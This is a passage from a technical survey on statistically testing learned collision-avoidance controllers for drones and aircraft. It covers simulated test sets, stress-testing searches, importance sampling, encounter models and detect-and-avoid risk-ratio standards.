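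Rounding is not enough for a drone that uses a camera, because tracing a collision backwards would require knowing every image the drone could see from a whole set of positions, and no simple formula gives those images. One problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* illustrates a possible approach for pictures of handwritten digits. It joins an image classifier to a second network that generates distorted versions of a picture, so that a verification program can analyse the two as one. The proof covers only the images that the second network can generate, so for a drone in a forest, that network would have to generate the view from every position, in every light and for every arrangement of branches.

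## Simulated tests: fixed scenario sets and searches for failures

Drones that fly by camera or lidar cannot be analyzed exhaustively, so the case for their safety rests on simulated flights and a small number of real ones. Most researchers choose a set of scenarios in advance and count the failures. Others let a program search for scenarios in which the controller fails. A fixed set can be used to bound the failure rate if its scenarios resemble independent random draws. A search is better at finding failures, but the result is much harder to interpret when it finds none.

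### What recent test sets contain

Test sets differ widely across four papers from 2025 and 2026. In *ScanDreamer*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) flew a depth-camera policy once through each of 1,560 simulated arenas. In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) used only 64 obstacle layouts but made far more runs, with 160 routes through each layout. In *LEARN*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran 50 trials, each with eight tiny drones crossing an obstacle field. Li and colleagues tested their high-speed policy in 20 simulated forests, five at each of four tree densities, from five starting points and at four speeds.

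| Test set | Layouts | Runs per layout | Total runs | Failed runs | Upper limit on failure rate, 95% confidence | Real flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1,560 | 1 | 1,560 | about 56 | 4.5% | none |
| Tan and colleagues | 64 | 160 | 10,240 | about 45 | 0.56% | 10 without contact, then a 12-leg circuit with one contact |
| Li and colleagues | 20 | 20 | 400 | 10 | 4.2% | several, in forests and a city |
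| Chiu and colleagues, straight crossing | 50 | 8 drones | 400 | 10 | 4.2% | groups of up to six drones, six indoor layouts |

These one-sided Clopper–Pearson limits treat every run as an independent draw, and each averages over a mix of conditions that the researchers chose. In Li and colleagues' tests, the controller failed in seven of 100 runs at a commanded 12 metres per second, three of 100 at 9, and none of 200 at 3 and 6. The overall limit of 4.2% is therefore too low for the fastest flights, where it should be about 13%, and too high for the two slowest speeds, where it would be 1.5%.

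Gao and colleagues' 3.6% collision rate is an average over three copies of the policy, trained the same way from different random seeds. The copies had nearly the same collision rate. But when they left out a penalty for flying sideways or backwards, the average rose to 9.9% and the copies differed much more, with a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points. So a test of one trained network is weak evidence about the next one from the same training program.

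The papers also define a collision differently. Gao and colleagues count a collision when the drone comes within 0.3 metres of an obstacle horizontally, and Azad and colleagues use a radius of 0.25 metres. Tan and colleagues treat the drone as a point and count a collision only if its centre enters an obstacle. In 5% of their runs, the centre passed within 1.8 centimetres of an obstacle's surface or went inside. A drone with a radius of more than 1.8 centimetres would therefore have hit an obstacle in at least 5% of the runs, over ten times the reported collision rate of 0.44%. Tan and colleagues suggest making obstacles look larger to the policy, which could restore a margin without retraining.

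Success rates need the same care. Tan and colleagues' comparison counts a run as a success if the drone gets within 0.2 metres of its goal, even if it hits an obstacle on the way. One existing method succeeded in 97.7% of runs and flew through an obstacle in 92.75% of them.

Another existing method had no collisions in the 10,240 runs. If those runs were independent draws, they would put its collision rate below 0.03%, but only for rooms with four well-spaced obstacles. Tan and colleagues then doubled the number of obstacles to eight and reduced the smallest gap between them from 1.4 metres to 0.5. The method's success rate fell from 100% to 58%, and in 5% of the 2,112 new runs the drone's centre went at least 0.38 metres inside an obstacle.

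There are too few real flights to answer the question. *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) reports 20 flights over 589 metres without a collision, which puts the collision rate below 14% per flight with about 95% confidence. The same policy failed in 14% of its simulated runs. At that failure rate, it would still have about a 5% chance of completing 20 real flights in a row.

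Li and colleagues report that an earlier policy called Newton completed all 20 of their simulated runs at a density of 0.25 obstacles per square metre. In a real forest with about one tree per square metre, however, the drone bobbed up and down until its camera lost sight of the target, and it crashed.

A controller trained for safety still needs such counts once training is finished. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) train a small drone to dodge moving obstacles under a constraint that limits the probability of a violation. They prove a bound on how far the policy can exceed that limit during training, but they describe this guarantee as loose, and their experiments did not meet the proof's conditions on the number of simulated flights and the size of each training step.

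### Why 24 maps with 12 starts are not 288 scenarios

Runs that share an obstacle layout are dependent, just as encounters that share a day's wind are. A dead end that traps a drone from one starting point will often trap it from another. Suppose a tester flies a drone from 12 starting points on each of 24 maps and sees no failures. If the 288 runs were independent, the 3/*N* rule would put the failure rate at about 1% or less.

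But if some maps contain a trap that makes the controller fail from every starting point, the test amounts to only 24 independent draws. If 11.7% of all maps had such a trap, 24 draws would include none of them 5% of the time. So the 288 runs show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate on new maps is below about 12%. This limit holds no matter how similar the runs on one map are, as long as the maps are drawn independently.

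In practice the maps usually matter to some extent without deciding everything. Statisticians describe this by the correlation ρ between two runs on the same map, which is 0 if the map makes no difference and 1 if it determines the result. With *m* runs per map, *N* runs are worth roughly

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.2, the 288 runs are worth 90, and the limit is 3.3%. Unfortunately, a clean record gives no estimate of ρ, because there are no failures to compare. A tester who wants to use a limit below 12% has to justify a value of ρ from other evidence.

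Chiu and colleagues' results show this kind of clustering. In a harder version of their task, where the drones also had to cross each other's paths, 84.3% of the drones reached their goals without a collision, and all eight did in 48% of trials. If the drones had failed independently, all eight would have succeeded in 26% of trials (0.843⁸). One reason for the difference is that a crash between two drones counts as two failures. In a standard statistical model, a correlation of slightly over 0.2 between the outcomes of drones in the same trial would produce the reported 48%.

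Whether to count drones or trials also depends on the claim. In the straight crossing, 2.5% of drones failed, but six of the 50 trials (12%) had at least one failure. An operator who always sends out eight drones together should use the failure rate per trial, which has an upper limit of 22%.

The number of layouts changes how the four test sets compare. Suppose a policy fails every run on certain layouts. If those layouts made up 14% of the total, Li and colleagues' 20 forests would still have a 5% chance of including none of them. The share that gives the same 5% chance is 5.8% for Chiu and colleagues' 50 trials, 4.6% for Tan and colleagues' 64 layouts, and 0.2% for Gao and colleagues' 1,560 arenas. Tan and colleagues made over six times as many runs as Gao and colleagues, but their test is much more likely to miss a rare kind of layout.

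The 1% limit is correct, however, if the drone will only ever fly in the 24 buildings on the tester's maps and the tester drew the starting points at random.

Otherwise, the remedy is easy in simulation, where a program can generate a new map for every run. In *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the researchers did the same with real obstacles by rearranging a 15-metre indoor course before each flight. Azad and colleagues instead reduce the problem statistically, by comparing two policies on the same scenes and treating the success rate in each scenario as one observation.

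Even with a new map for every run, the tests cover only the kinds of maps that the program can generate. In Gao and colleagues' arenas, every obstacle is an upright box 3.5 metres tall that spans the whole range of permitted altitudes, so no arena will contain an overhanging branch.

### Searching for the likeliest collision

When a good controller is tested on random encounters, nearly all of them end safely. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) uses the results of earlier runs to steer later ones towards a failure. It treats each run as a game between a search program and the controller. At each time step, the search program chooses a disturbance, such as a gust, a sensor error or a manoeuvre by the intruder, then the controller responds and the simulator moves the aircraft. The run ends with a collision or when time runs out.

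A program that tried only to cause collisions would soon find absurd ones, because a sufficiently aggressive intruder can hit almost anything. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the likeliest path to a collision. For ACAS X, the family of systems to which ACAS Xu belongs, *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) gives a scoring rule that amounts to

score = Σ log *p*(*xₜ* | *sₜ*) if the encounter ends in a near mid-air collision, and −∞ if it does not,

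where *xₜ* is the disturbance at time *t*, *sₜ* is the state of the simulation, and *p* is the assumed probability density of that disturbance. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the colliding path with the highest score is the most probable one. An infinite penalty gives no hint about which misses came close. Other versions use a finite penalty that grows with the miss distance, which gives the search a direction to follow.

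The rule favours sustained small disturbances over single large ones. Suppose the intruder's acceleration follows a bell curve each second, and a collision requires accelerations that add up to four standard deviations. One second of acceleration at four standard deviations lowers the score by 4²/2 = 8. Spreading the same total over 16 seconds requires a quarter of a standard deviation each second and lowers the score by 16 × 0.25²/2 = 0.5. The sustained drift is about 1,800 times as likely, and it is harder to think of when writing scenarios by hand.

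This ranking depends on the disturbance model. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different times are independent, but a real gust often lasts for several seconds. The model therefore underestimates how likely long gusts are, and the search may rank the collisions they cause too low.

The probability of the most likely path is also a poor guide to the total probability of a collision. If that path has a probability of one in a million and 10,000 other paths have a probability of one in 100 million each, the others together are 100 times as likely.

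The ACAS X simulator models the sensors, aircraft and pilots in detail, so the search cannot easily set every disturbance directly. Instead, it chooses seeds for the simulator's random number generator, and each seed determines which disturbances the simulator draws from its own model. Lee and colleagues explore sequences of seeds with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the choices tried so far. The algorithm returns most often to promising branches, occasionally tries neglected ones, and estimates the value of a new branch by simulating the rest of the encounter with random seeds.

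Lee and colleagues applied this method to prototypes of ACAS X while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it. They searched encounters with two and three aircraft for near mid-air collisions and reported the results to the development team. Bak and Tran's exhaustive analysis had to assume perfect sensors and an intruder that never turns. A search needs only a working simulator, so it can include sensor noise and pilots' delays. The prototypes were not neural networks, but the method would work the same way on a neural network because it doesn't use the controller's internals.

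A second version runs two simulators side by side and looks for encounters in which ACAS X fails but TCAS, the older system it was meant to replace, does not. Random sampling is especially unlikely to find these encounters because both conditions must hold. They show developers where ACAS X is weaker, but whether it is more dangerous overall depends on the average risk across all encounters.

### Searching for the worst outcome

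Most other search methods ignore likelihood and try to make the outcome as bad as possible. For collision avoidance, that means minimising the separation *d*(*s*) over the scenario space. Lee and colleagues mention simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a scenario and sometimes accepts one with a larger separation to escape a local minimum. Another method grows a branching tree of simulated flights from the starting state towards a failure. These searches work best when a smaller separation indicates that a collision is nearby in the scenario space. If an inch's difference in position can reverse the controller's turn, the scenarios around a failure may all have wide margins, leaving nothing to guide the search to it.

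A severe test can come from a fixed scenario set as well as from a search. *OmniRisk* uses "adversarial" for the hardest setting in a fixed grid, with six obstacles at 10 metres per second. The drone's mean clearance in that setting was 0.46 metres, yet it hit a moving obstacle in 12% of the 50 trials.

In the drone track of the Search-Based and Fuzz Testing workshop's (SBFT) 2024 competition, each entry was a program that placed a few large boxes along the route of a simulated drone. The drone ran PX4, an open-source autopilot, with its camera-based avoidance software, and an entry scored when the drone hit a box or passed too close. That software is a conventional planner, so the crashes are not evidence against learned policies. The scores also don't measure the drone's safety, because they compare how well the programs find failures without showing how many dangerous arrangements remain.

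Any search for the worst outcome may end up with scenarios that no controller could survive. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) met this problem in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, which covers learned controllers that decide how fast to send data over a computer network or which server should handle a job. They point out that a search for the lowest performance often finds network outages in which every controller does badly. They search instead for the largest regret, the difference between what the best available alternative achieves in a scenario and what the learned controller achieves. In one scenario with a fast connection and occasional lost data, a learned controller called Sage sent 94% less data than a conventional one.

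The same idea would suit collision avoidance. A tester could run each encounter twice, once with the learned controller and once with the ACAS Xu table or a slow but thorough planner. If a fast intruder hit the ownship in both runs, the encounter would score zero, so the search would concentrate on collisions that the learned controller could have avoided.

Hè and colleagues also explain why a common kind of adversarial test, which makes small changes to a neural network's inputs until its output goes wrong, is unsuitable here. Sage receives 69 numbers, and changing them freely can produce combinations that no real network connection could. A drone's 144 lidar readings have the same problem, because moving a single tree changes many of them together. A search that moves the tree and lets the simulator calculate the readings can find only situations that are possible in the simulated world.

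### Estimating the rate of rare failures

A search concentrates on dangerous scenarios, so the share of its runs that fail says nothing about the failure rate in service. Importance sampling corrects for this. The tester draws scenarios from a proposal distribution, which produces dangerous ones more often, and gives each failure a weight. Let *f*(*s*) be the probability density of scenario *s* in service and *g*(*s*) its density under the proposal. The estimated failure rate from *N* runs is

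(1/*N*) × the sum of *f*(*sᵢ*)/*g*(*sᵢ*) over the runs that fail.

If the proposal makes a scenario 50 times as common as it is in service, each failure in that scenario counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every scenario in which the controller fails.

Suppose 1% of encounters involve a very fast intruder, and one in 1,000 of those ends in a near mid-air collision. The failure rate from this cause is then one in 100,000, so random sampling would need 500,000 runs to produce five failures on average. If the proposal makes half of the encounters fast, 10,000 runs will include about 5,000 fast encounters and, on average, five failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.02/10,000 = 10⁻⁵. This matches the true rate and takes one-fiftieth as many runs.

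Suppose there is also a second cause of failure that the tester hasn't thought of. In 20% of encounters, the intruder turns late, and one in 2,000 of those ends in a near mid-air collision. This adds 10⁻⁴ to the failure rate, ten times as much as the fast intruders add. But if only 0.1% of the encounters drawn from the proposal have late turns, the 10,000 runs contain about ten of them, and the chance that any of those fails is 0.5%. So in 99.5% of such tests, the tester sees only the failures with fast intruders. Five of those failures give an estimate of 10⁻⁵, with a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 2.3 × 10⁻⁵. The true rate is 11 × 10⁻⁵, far above the interval.

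The estimator is still right on average, but only because in the remaining 0.5% of tests a single failure with a weight of 200 raises the estimate to about 2%, almost 200 times too high. If the proposal never produces a late turn, even the average is wrong, and more runs only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

The usual precaution is to draw some of the scenarios from the service distribution. If half of the 10,000 runs are ordinary random encounters, no weight can exceed 2, and a single failure can no longer distort the result so badly. But those 5,000 runs would have only about a 40% chance of including at least one late-turn failure. If they show no failures of an unexpected kind, the tester can conclude only that such failures have a combined rate below 3 in 5,000. Importance sampling takes far fewer runs to measure failures that the tester already suspects, but it may do no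 better than plain random testing for unsuspected ones.

Choosing a good proposal by hand is difficult when a scenario has many variables. The cross-entropy method instead runs a batch of scenarios, fits the proposal to the worst ones and repeats. Lee and colleagues mention it as an earlier way to speed up such tests. It helps the tester find rare failures, but a proposal fitted to one group of bad scenarios tends to miss other groups.

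Subset simulation breaks a very rare event into a series of more likely steps. The tester runs 1,000 random encounters and keeps the 100 with the smallest separation. The tester then makes small random changes to these to produce 900 new encounters that are at least as close, and again keeps the closest 100 of the 1,000. Each round keeps about a tenth of the encounters, so if those kept in the sixth round are collisions, the estimated probability of a collision is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. This takes 5,500 accepted encounters, whereas plain random testing would need a million runs to see one collision on average. The estimate is rough because each changed encounter resembles the one it came from.

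It also assumes that searching near the closest misses will lead to the collisions. If the closest 100 encounters in the first round all involve fast intruders, while the late turns that cause collisions are found among encounters with comfortable margins, the first selection discards the late turns and later rounds are unlikely to recover them. The final estimate then has the same fault as one from a bad proposal.

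More recently, researchers have begun training generative models to produce failing scenarios, including diffusion models, the kind used to produce images. The model learns from the worst runs so far and proposes new scenarios, the simulator tests them, and the results become the next training data. Such a model can represent several separate kinds of failure, which a single bell-shaped proposal distribution cannot. But it learns only from what earlier runs found, so it may still miss some kinds of failure even when the ones it generates vary widely.

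### When a strong search finds nothing

Even a good search program can make a million runs against a controller, find no collision and still miss a failure. Suppose we changed the controller so that it failed only in one small region containing none of those million scenarios. The program chooses each new scenario using only the results of earlier ones, so if we ran it again with the same random seed, it would try the same scenarios, get the same results and again report no collision.

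Ruling out these hidden regions takes a separate guarantee, such as a proved Lipschitz constant or an exhaustive analysis. The tree search in adaptive stress testing approaches the best answer as the number of runs grows without limit, but we can't tell from this how close it is after a million runs.

Hè and colleagues state the condition openly. Let *R*(*e*) be the controller's regret in scenario *e*, and let *ê* be the scenario that their search returns. Their theorem says

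largest regret in the whole space ≤ *R*(*ê*) + ε + δ.

Here ε is the amount by which the search falls short of the best score it could have found, and δ is the error, in the true worst case, from comparing the controller with a few existing methods instead of the best possible reference. The worst-case regret is always at least *R*(*ê*), because the controller has that regret in scenario *ê*. The result guarantees that the worst case is not much worse only if ε and δ are small.

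The theorem takes ε as given. Measuring ε requires knowing the best possible score, which is what the search was trying to find. Hè and colleagues write that they do not claim any particular learning algorithm always gets close enough.

For a drone, the corresponding statement is simpler because measuring separation doesn't require a reference controller. If the smallest separation a search finds is 620 feet, the true worst case is at least 620 − ε feet. This rules out a separation of 500 feet or less only if someone has shown that ε is below 120 feet.

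Hè and colleagues' experiments suggest that ε can be large. On three learned controllers, their search found performance gaps between 1.6 and 7 times as large as those found by the best of four other methods. Random sampling was the best of those four on two of the controllers. Treating the other methods' results as the worst case would have underestimated it by at least those factors, and a better search might find even larger gaps.

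Defenders of search can answer that it finds faults with little effort so that engineers can repair them, even though it should not be used as a proof. Hè and colleagues turned the failures they found into simple rules that correct the controller's action in risky states. The first set of rules removed 79–85% of the performance gap without retraining. The rules also generalised to difficult scenarios from other search methods, which had not been used to write them. Two further rounds of search and repair brought the remaining gap close to its normal level.

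It is worth searching for failures before a random test, because repairing them makes the controller more likely to pass. If search and repair lower its failure rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, its chance of completing 2,995 random runs without a failure rises from 5% to 74%. The random test is still needed as evidence that the controller is good enough, and it takes the same number of runs, all on fresh scenarios.

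A search that finds no failures can still be evidence that none exist, and that evidence is stronger if the search program is more likely to find a failure when there is one. Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that its controller can fail somewhere in the scenario space. An empty result lowers that chance to 9% if the program would find such a failure 90% of the time, but only to 41% if it would find one 30% of the time.

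Testers can estimate this success rate by running the program on controllers with known failures. The ACAS Xu networks are a good choice because Bak and Tran published collisions involving fast ownships that did not occur in 150 million random runs of the same kind. Engineers can also plant faults in a copy of their own controller and count how many the program finds. The resulting success rate applies to faults like the planted ones, so a program that finds every planted fault near a head-on encounter may still miss one in a tail chase.

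## Encounter statistics and flight records

A search program can find a possible collision, but it can't measure how often the situation that leads to it occurs in real traffic. Aviation engineers have worked on that question since the 1980s, when they began testing TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that airliners carry today. They fit a probability model to radar recordings, draw many encounters from it, and simulate each one with and without the avoidance system. Comparing the results gives the system's risk ratio, which is the evidence for the comparative claim.

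### From radar tracks to simulated encounters

An encounter model is a probability model that generates pairs of flight paths passing close to each other. According to Katz and colleagues, engineers build one by searching radar recordings for aircraft that came close, extracting variables such as altitude and speed, and fitting a joint distribution to them. The distribution has to be joint because the variables are related. Aircraft at high altitude tend to fly faster, so a model that drew altitude and speed separately would generate unrealistic traffic. The US models that preceded ACAS X use nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States.

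Most of these models consist of two Bayesian networks, which record how each variable depends on the others. One generates the starting situation, and the other generates each later time step from the one before it until both aircraft have complete paths. Each encounter is an independent draw from a stated distribution, so the bounds for random tests apply.

Correlated models cover aircraft that are in contact with air traffic control and carry transponders, which answer radar signals. If two of these aircraft converge, a controller may turn one away, so their paths depend on each other and the model generates both together. Uncorrelated models cover aircraft that fly by sight without a controller coordinating them. These models generate each path separately and then combine two into an encounter, so they leave out any turn one pilot makes on seeing the other.

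The simulations can be very large. Lincoln Laboratory (2018) tested a new version of TCAS on 500,000 encounters from the US correlated model, with various combinations of equipment and pilot response. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* compares TCAS with its intended successor, ACAS Xa, over encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. The European model used to generate those encounters is based on a little over 12 million hours of recorded flight.

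There were about 2,500 simulated hours for every recorded one, which makes the sampling error tiny but doesn't account for situations missing from the recordings. If a type of encounter never occurs in 12 million recorded hours, it could still happen as often as once every 4 million hours under the zero-failure bound. Thirty billion hours of real flight could then contain 7,500 such encounters, while the simulation might contain none.

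The ACAS Xu networks were also tested in simulations of this kind. An early evaluation used 1.5 million encounters. At the near mid-air collision rate Julian and colleagues measured, about 1.45 × 10⁻⁴, that many encounters would contain about 220 near-collisions, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 13%. The rate is about 13 times the one Bak and Tran found by sampling level, straight-flying encounters evenly, but the two simulations used different assumptions about traffic and flight.

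Small drones and new aircraft types have much less data behind them. Katz and colleagues list infrastructure maps among the sources for small-drone models, and note that engineers must rely on expert knowledge where a new type has too few recorded flights. *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (2019) describes what encounters with drones may look like but leaves out how often they happen. That frequency is necessary for an absolute risk, because

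collisions per flight hour = encounters per flight hour × chance of a collision in an encounter without the system × risk ratio.

An encounter model can supply the last two terms. If the first is unknown, a risk ratio of 0.1 means that the system prevents nine-tenths of collisions, but we can't calculate how many would still occur.

### Four counts from a delivery drone

*DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at Amazon Prime Air, compares two rules for avoiding crewed aircraft. DAA stands for detect and avoid, the sensors and software that replace a pilot's lookout. Both rules are geometric formulas, not learned policies, but the same method would work for a neural network.

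The drone detects an aircraft less than a kilometre away and has only seconds to react. It shifts up to 30 metres from its planned route in one direction, keeps its forward speed, and starts to return 20 seconds after the manoeuvre began. The rules differ only in how they choose the direction.

The simpler rule steers directly away from the point where the intruder is expected to pass. The other rule accounts for cameras measuring direction well but distance poorly. Because of these errors, the intruder's possible positions at closest approach lie near a plane that contains both aircraft's directions of flight. The second rule therefore moves the drone at right angles to this plane, away from all of those positions.

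Callari and colleagues simulated 10,000 encounters with helicopters, fixed-wing aircraft, ultralights and hot-air balloons. They used Lincoln Laboratory's uncorrelated models for all types except balloons, which needed a separate model. They ran each encounter twice, with the same intruder path and planned route. In one run the drone took no avoiding action, and in the other it manoeuvred if its detection software raised an alert. The simulation included the software's missed detections and position errors. An encounter counted as a collision if the intruder entered a cylinder around the drone, 7 metres in radius and 7 metres high, or, for balloons, a sphere 17.5 metres in radius.

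Each pair of runs has one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Away from the predicted position | Away from the plane |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided: collision only without the manoeuvre | 947 | 955 |
| Caused: collision only with the manoeuvre | 48 | 9 |
| Unresolved: collision in both runs | 33 | 25 |
| Safe in both runs | 8,972 | 9,011 |
| Risk ratio | 8.27% | 3.47% |
| Upper limit on the risk ratio, 95% confidence | 9.94% | 4.62% |

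The risk ratio is

(caused + unresolved) / (avoided + unresolved).

This ratio is 81/980 for the simpler rule and 34/980 for the plane rule. The formula does not include encounters that were safe in both runs.

Including balloons lowers both overall risk ratios. Balloons took part in 13% of the encounters but in 566 of the 980 collisions that occurred without a manoeuvre, and both rules avoided all but one of those 566. Without the balloons, the risk ratios would be 19.3% and 8.0%. Callari and colleagues did not weight the aircraft types by how common they are, and they recommend using the separate figures for each type if the traffic mix differs.

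Which rule performs better also depends on how much room the drone has. When Callari and colleagues halved the vertical room to 15 metres, the simpler rule had a risk ratio of 8.8% and the plane rule 12.7%. The plane rule usually sends the drone up or down, so this halved its displacement in most encounters. A risk ratio therefore applies to one combination of aircraft, sensor, manoeuvre limits and traffic. NRC Canada's *Transport Canada Airborne Detect and Avoid Flight Trials 2022/2023* (2024) similarly concludes from flights with three sensors that each combination of sensor, drone and airspace needs its own assessment.

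### Collisions that the system causes

Under the simpler rule, the drone's own manoeuvre caused 48 of the 81 remaining collisions. With ultralights, it caused 17 of 20. The ACAS Xu networks' manoeuvres also caused a collision in Bak and Tran's tail chase. The risk ratio counts these collisions together with those the system failed to prevent, so a system can have a good ratio and still cause collisions.

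Suppose two systems face the same 10,000 encounters, of which 100 would end in a collision if the drone did nothing. System A prevents 90 of those collisions and causes no new ones. System B prevents all 100 but causes ten collisions among the other 9,900 encounters. Both have a risk ratio of 0.1.

Now suppose both systems move to busier airspace, with the same 100 dangerous encounters but ten times as many harmless ones. System A still has ten collisions, but System B causes about 100, as many as would occur with no avoidance system, so its risk ratio rises to 1.

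The same calculation for the delivery drone gives risk ratios of 52% for the simpler rule and 12% for the plane rule, compared with 8% and 3% in the study. These figures probably overstate the effect, because many of the additional harmless encounters would be wide passes that trigger no manoeuvre. Even so, the number of collisions caused by avoidance manoeuvres should have its own limit.

Test selection can hide caused collisions even more thoroughly. If a tester saves computing time by simulating only encounters that would end in a collision without the controller, the count of caused collisions is always zero. Importance sampling has the same weakness when it concentrates on such encounters. This matters more for a neural network than for a simple formula, because the network may command a turn when nobody expected it to act.

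### What the standards require

The standards organisation ASTM's specification F3442 covers smaller drones that may encounter crewed aircraft. For intruders that do not broadcast their position, the 2023 edition limits the risk ratio to 0.3 for near mid-air collisions and 0.5 for loss of well clear, according to *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024) by ASSURE, a university research alliance funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Loss of well clear is a breach of a larger volume than the one used for near mid-air collisions, extending about 2,000 feet horizontally.

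A limit of 0.3 still lets almost a third of near-collisions happen. It is based on a comparison with human pilots. When two crewed aircraft meet, either pilot may see the other and turn. A small drone is so hard to see that its detect-and-avoid system has to do the work of both pilots.

*Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023) estimates a near mid-air collision risk ratio of 0.004 to 0.24 for two crewed aircraft. The drone's limit of 0.3 is worse than that entire range, but a near mid-air collision with a small drone is less likely to be an actual collision because the drone takes up less space. Adjusted for this, the figures are 0.0003 for a drone at the limit and 0.0001 to 0.006 for crewed aircraft. The paper concludes that the drone standard is at least as safe as current practice, which is true for most of the range but not for the best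 pairs of pilots, whose figure is a third of the drone's.

ASSURE tested how well student pilots spotted other aircraft in flight. The pilots wore eye-tracking glasses and did not learn the purpose of the test until afterwards. They saw another small aeroplane in 55 of 60 encounters, a helicopter in 33 of 79 and a drone in 22 of 50. The drone had an 18-foot wingspan, larger than most delivery drones, yet pilots who saw it did so at an average distance of only 2,073 feet. ASSURE then simulated thousands of encounters between crewed aircraft, using a model fitted to such data, and found that the 0.3 and 0.5 limits were in line with human performance under most assumptions about pilots' attentiveness. In October 2025, ASSURE's report was still awaiting FAA review.

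The standard near mid-air collision cylinder is a rough measure. According to *Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation* (2023), its dimensions come from pilots' estimates of distance in about 4,500 near misses in 1968. The paper expresses doubt that they suit two drones with wingspans of a metre or less.

The delivery drone's 3.47% is also not comparable with ASTM's limit of 0.3, because the two figures use different volumes. ASTM defines a near mid-air collision by a cylinder that extends 500 feet sideways and 100 feet up and down, while the study uses a much smaller one. The drone may move at most 30 metres (98 feet) from its route. If an intruder flies straight at it, that can be enough to avoid the study's cylinder but not ASTM's.

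ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025), the current edition, does not prescribe how a detect-and-avoid system works, so a neural network could qualify just as a table could. It applies to drones up to 25 feet across that fly below 100 knots and meet small crewed aircraft no more than once every four days on average. It does not cover trees, buildings, terrain or birds, so it sets no limits for the policies that fly among obstacles. For encounters between two drones, it defines a measure but leaves the limits to later work. The measure follows DO-396, a document from the US standards body RTCA, and uses a smaller cylinder. Another RTCA document, DO-365, covers larger remotely piloted aircraft.

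Showing that a system meets a limit of 0.3 can take fewer than 1,000 encounters. The number needed depends on how many would end in a near-collision without the system. If 85 would, and 17 near-collisions remain with the system, the observed ratio is 0.2 and the upper limit at 95% confidence is 0.3. When one encounter in ten is dangerous, as in the Amazon study, 850 encounters are enough. If only one in 1,000 were dangerous, it would take 85,000. It is harder to show that the encounters represent real traffic and that the simulator represents the drone.

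ASTM's (2026) guide to testing these systems describes a procedure in which developers first use flight tests to check the models of the system's components, then calculate the risk ratios in simulation. Flying enough dangerous encounters to measure a ratio directly would be expensive and unsafe.

### Thirty million hours without a failure

A record of real flights does not depend on an encounter model, but it takes a very long time to show that a failure is rare. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) and *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explained this problem for software.

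If failures occur at a constant rate, the 3/*N* limit for test runs without a failure also applies to flight hours. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour therefore takes about 3/10⁻⁷ = 30 million flight hours without a failure.

A single drone would need about 3,400 years of continuous flight. A fleet of 1,000 drones, each flying eight hours a day, would need ten years. Katz and colleagues report that the world's jet airliners fly 75 million hours a year, so together they fly that much in about five months.

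Littlewood and Strigini also considered a tester who starts out believing that every failure rate is equally plausible. If the tester then sees *t* hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another *s* hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%. Justifying more confidence would take evidence beyond those hours.

Showing that drones match the safety record of crewed aviation would also take a lot of flying. Katz and colleagues put the rate of mid-air collisions in US general aviation, which includes most private flying, at about one per 4 million flight hours. To show with 95% confidence that its drones do no worse, an operator would need 12 million hours without a collision. For jet airliners the rate is about one per 650 million hours, so showing the same would take nearly 2 billion collision-free hours, or 26 years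 of the world's jet traffic.

Even the airliner figure is uncertain, because it may be based on a single accident. The January 2025 collision over Washington was the first mid-air collision involving a jet airliner anywhere in the world in nine years. At today's traffic, nine years is about 675 million flight hours, so the rate corresponds to roughly one accident over that period. If that accident is the only one counted, the 95% interval runs from one in 26 billion hours to one in 117 million.

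Most flight hours do not test collision avoidance. Suppose a drone flies eight hours a day and meets a crewed aircraft once every four days, the highest rate that ASTM's specification assumes. A million flight hours then contain about 31,000 encounters. If one in 1,000 of these would have ended in a near-collision without the system, the whole record contains about 31 real tests of the system, compared with 980 in the Amazon simulation.

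A flight record also doesn't show what would have happened without the manoeuvre. If the drone turns and no collision follows, nobody knows whether the turn was needed to prevent one. If it turns and collides, the record alone may not show whether the aircraft would have passed safely without the turn. Investigators can reconstruct the encounter in a simulator and remove the turn, but the answer again depends on the simulator.

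Software updates shorten the useful record further. The 30 million hours apply to an unchanged system, and hours flown with an old version support a new one only if someone can show that the change doesn't matter. That is difficult for a retrained network, because training can alter its response in every situation. If the fleet of 1,000 drones receives a new network every month, each version flies about 240,000 hours. A month without failures shows only that the failure rate is below one in 80,000 hours, however many years the fleet has been flying. Simulated encounters avoid this problem because engineers can rerun all of them after each update.

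### What trials and accidents add

Real flights are most useful for finding conditions that nobody put in the model. During the development of ACAS Xa, the team flew 279 scripted encounters. They chose encounters that kept the aircraft safely apart throughout, so the flights provide little evidence of how often the system fails in dangerous ones. If the encounters had been drawn at random, 279 without a failure would have put the failure rate below about 1%. Katz and colleagues explain that the flights helped the team correct the simulator, hear pilots' opinions of the alerts and find performance problems.

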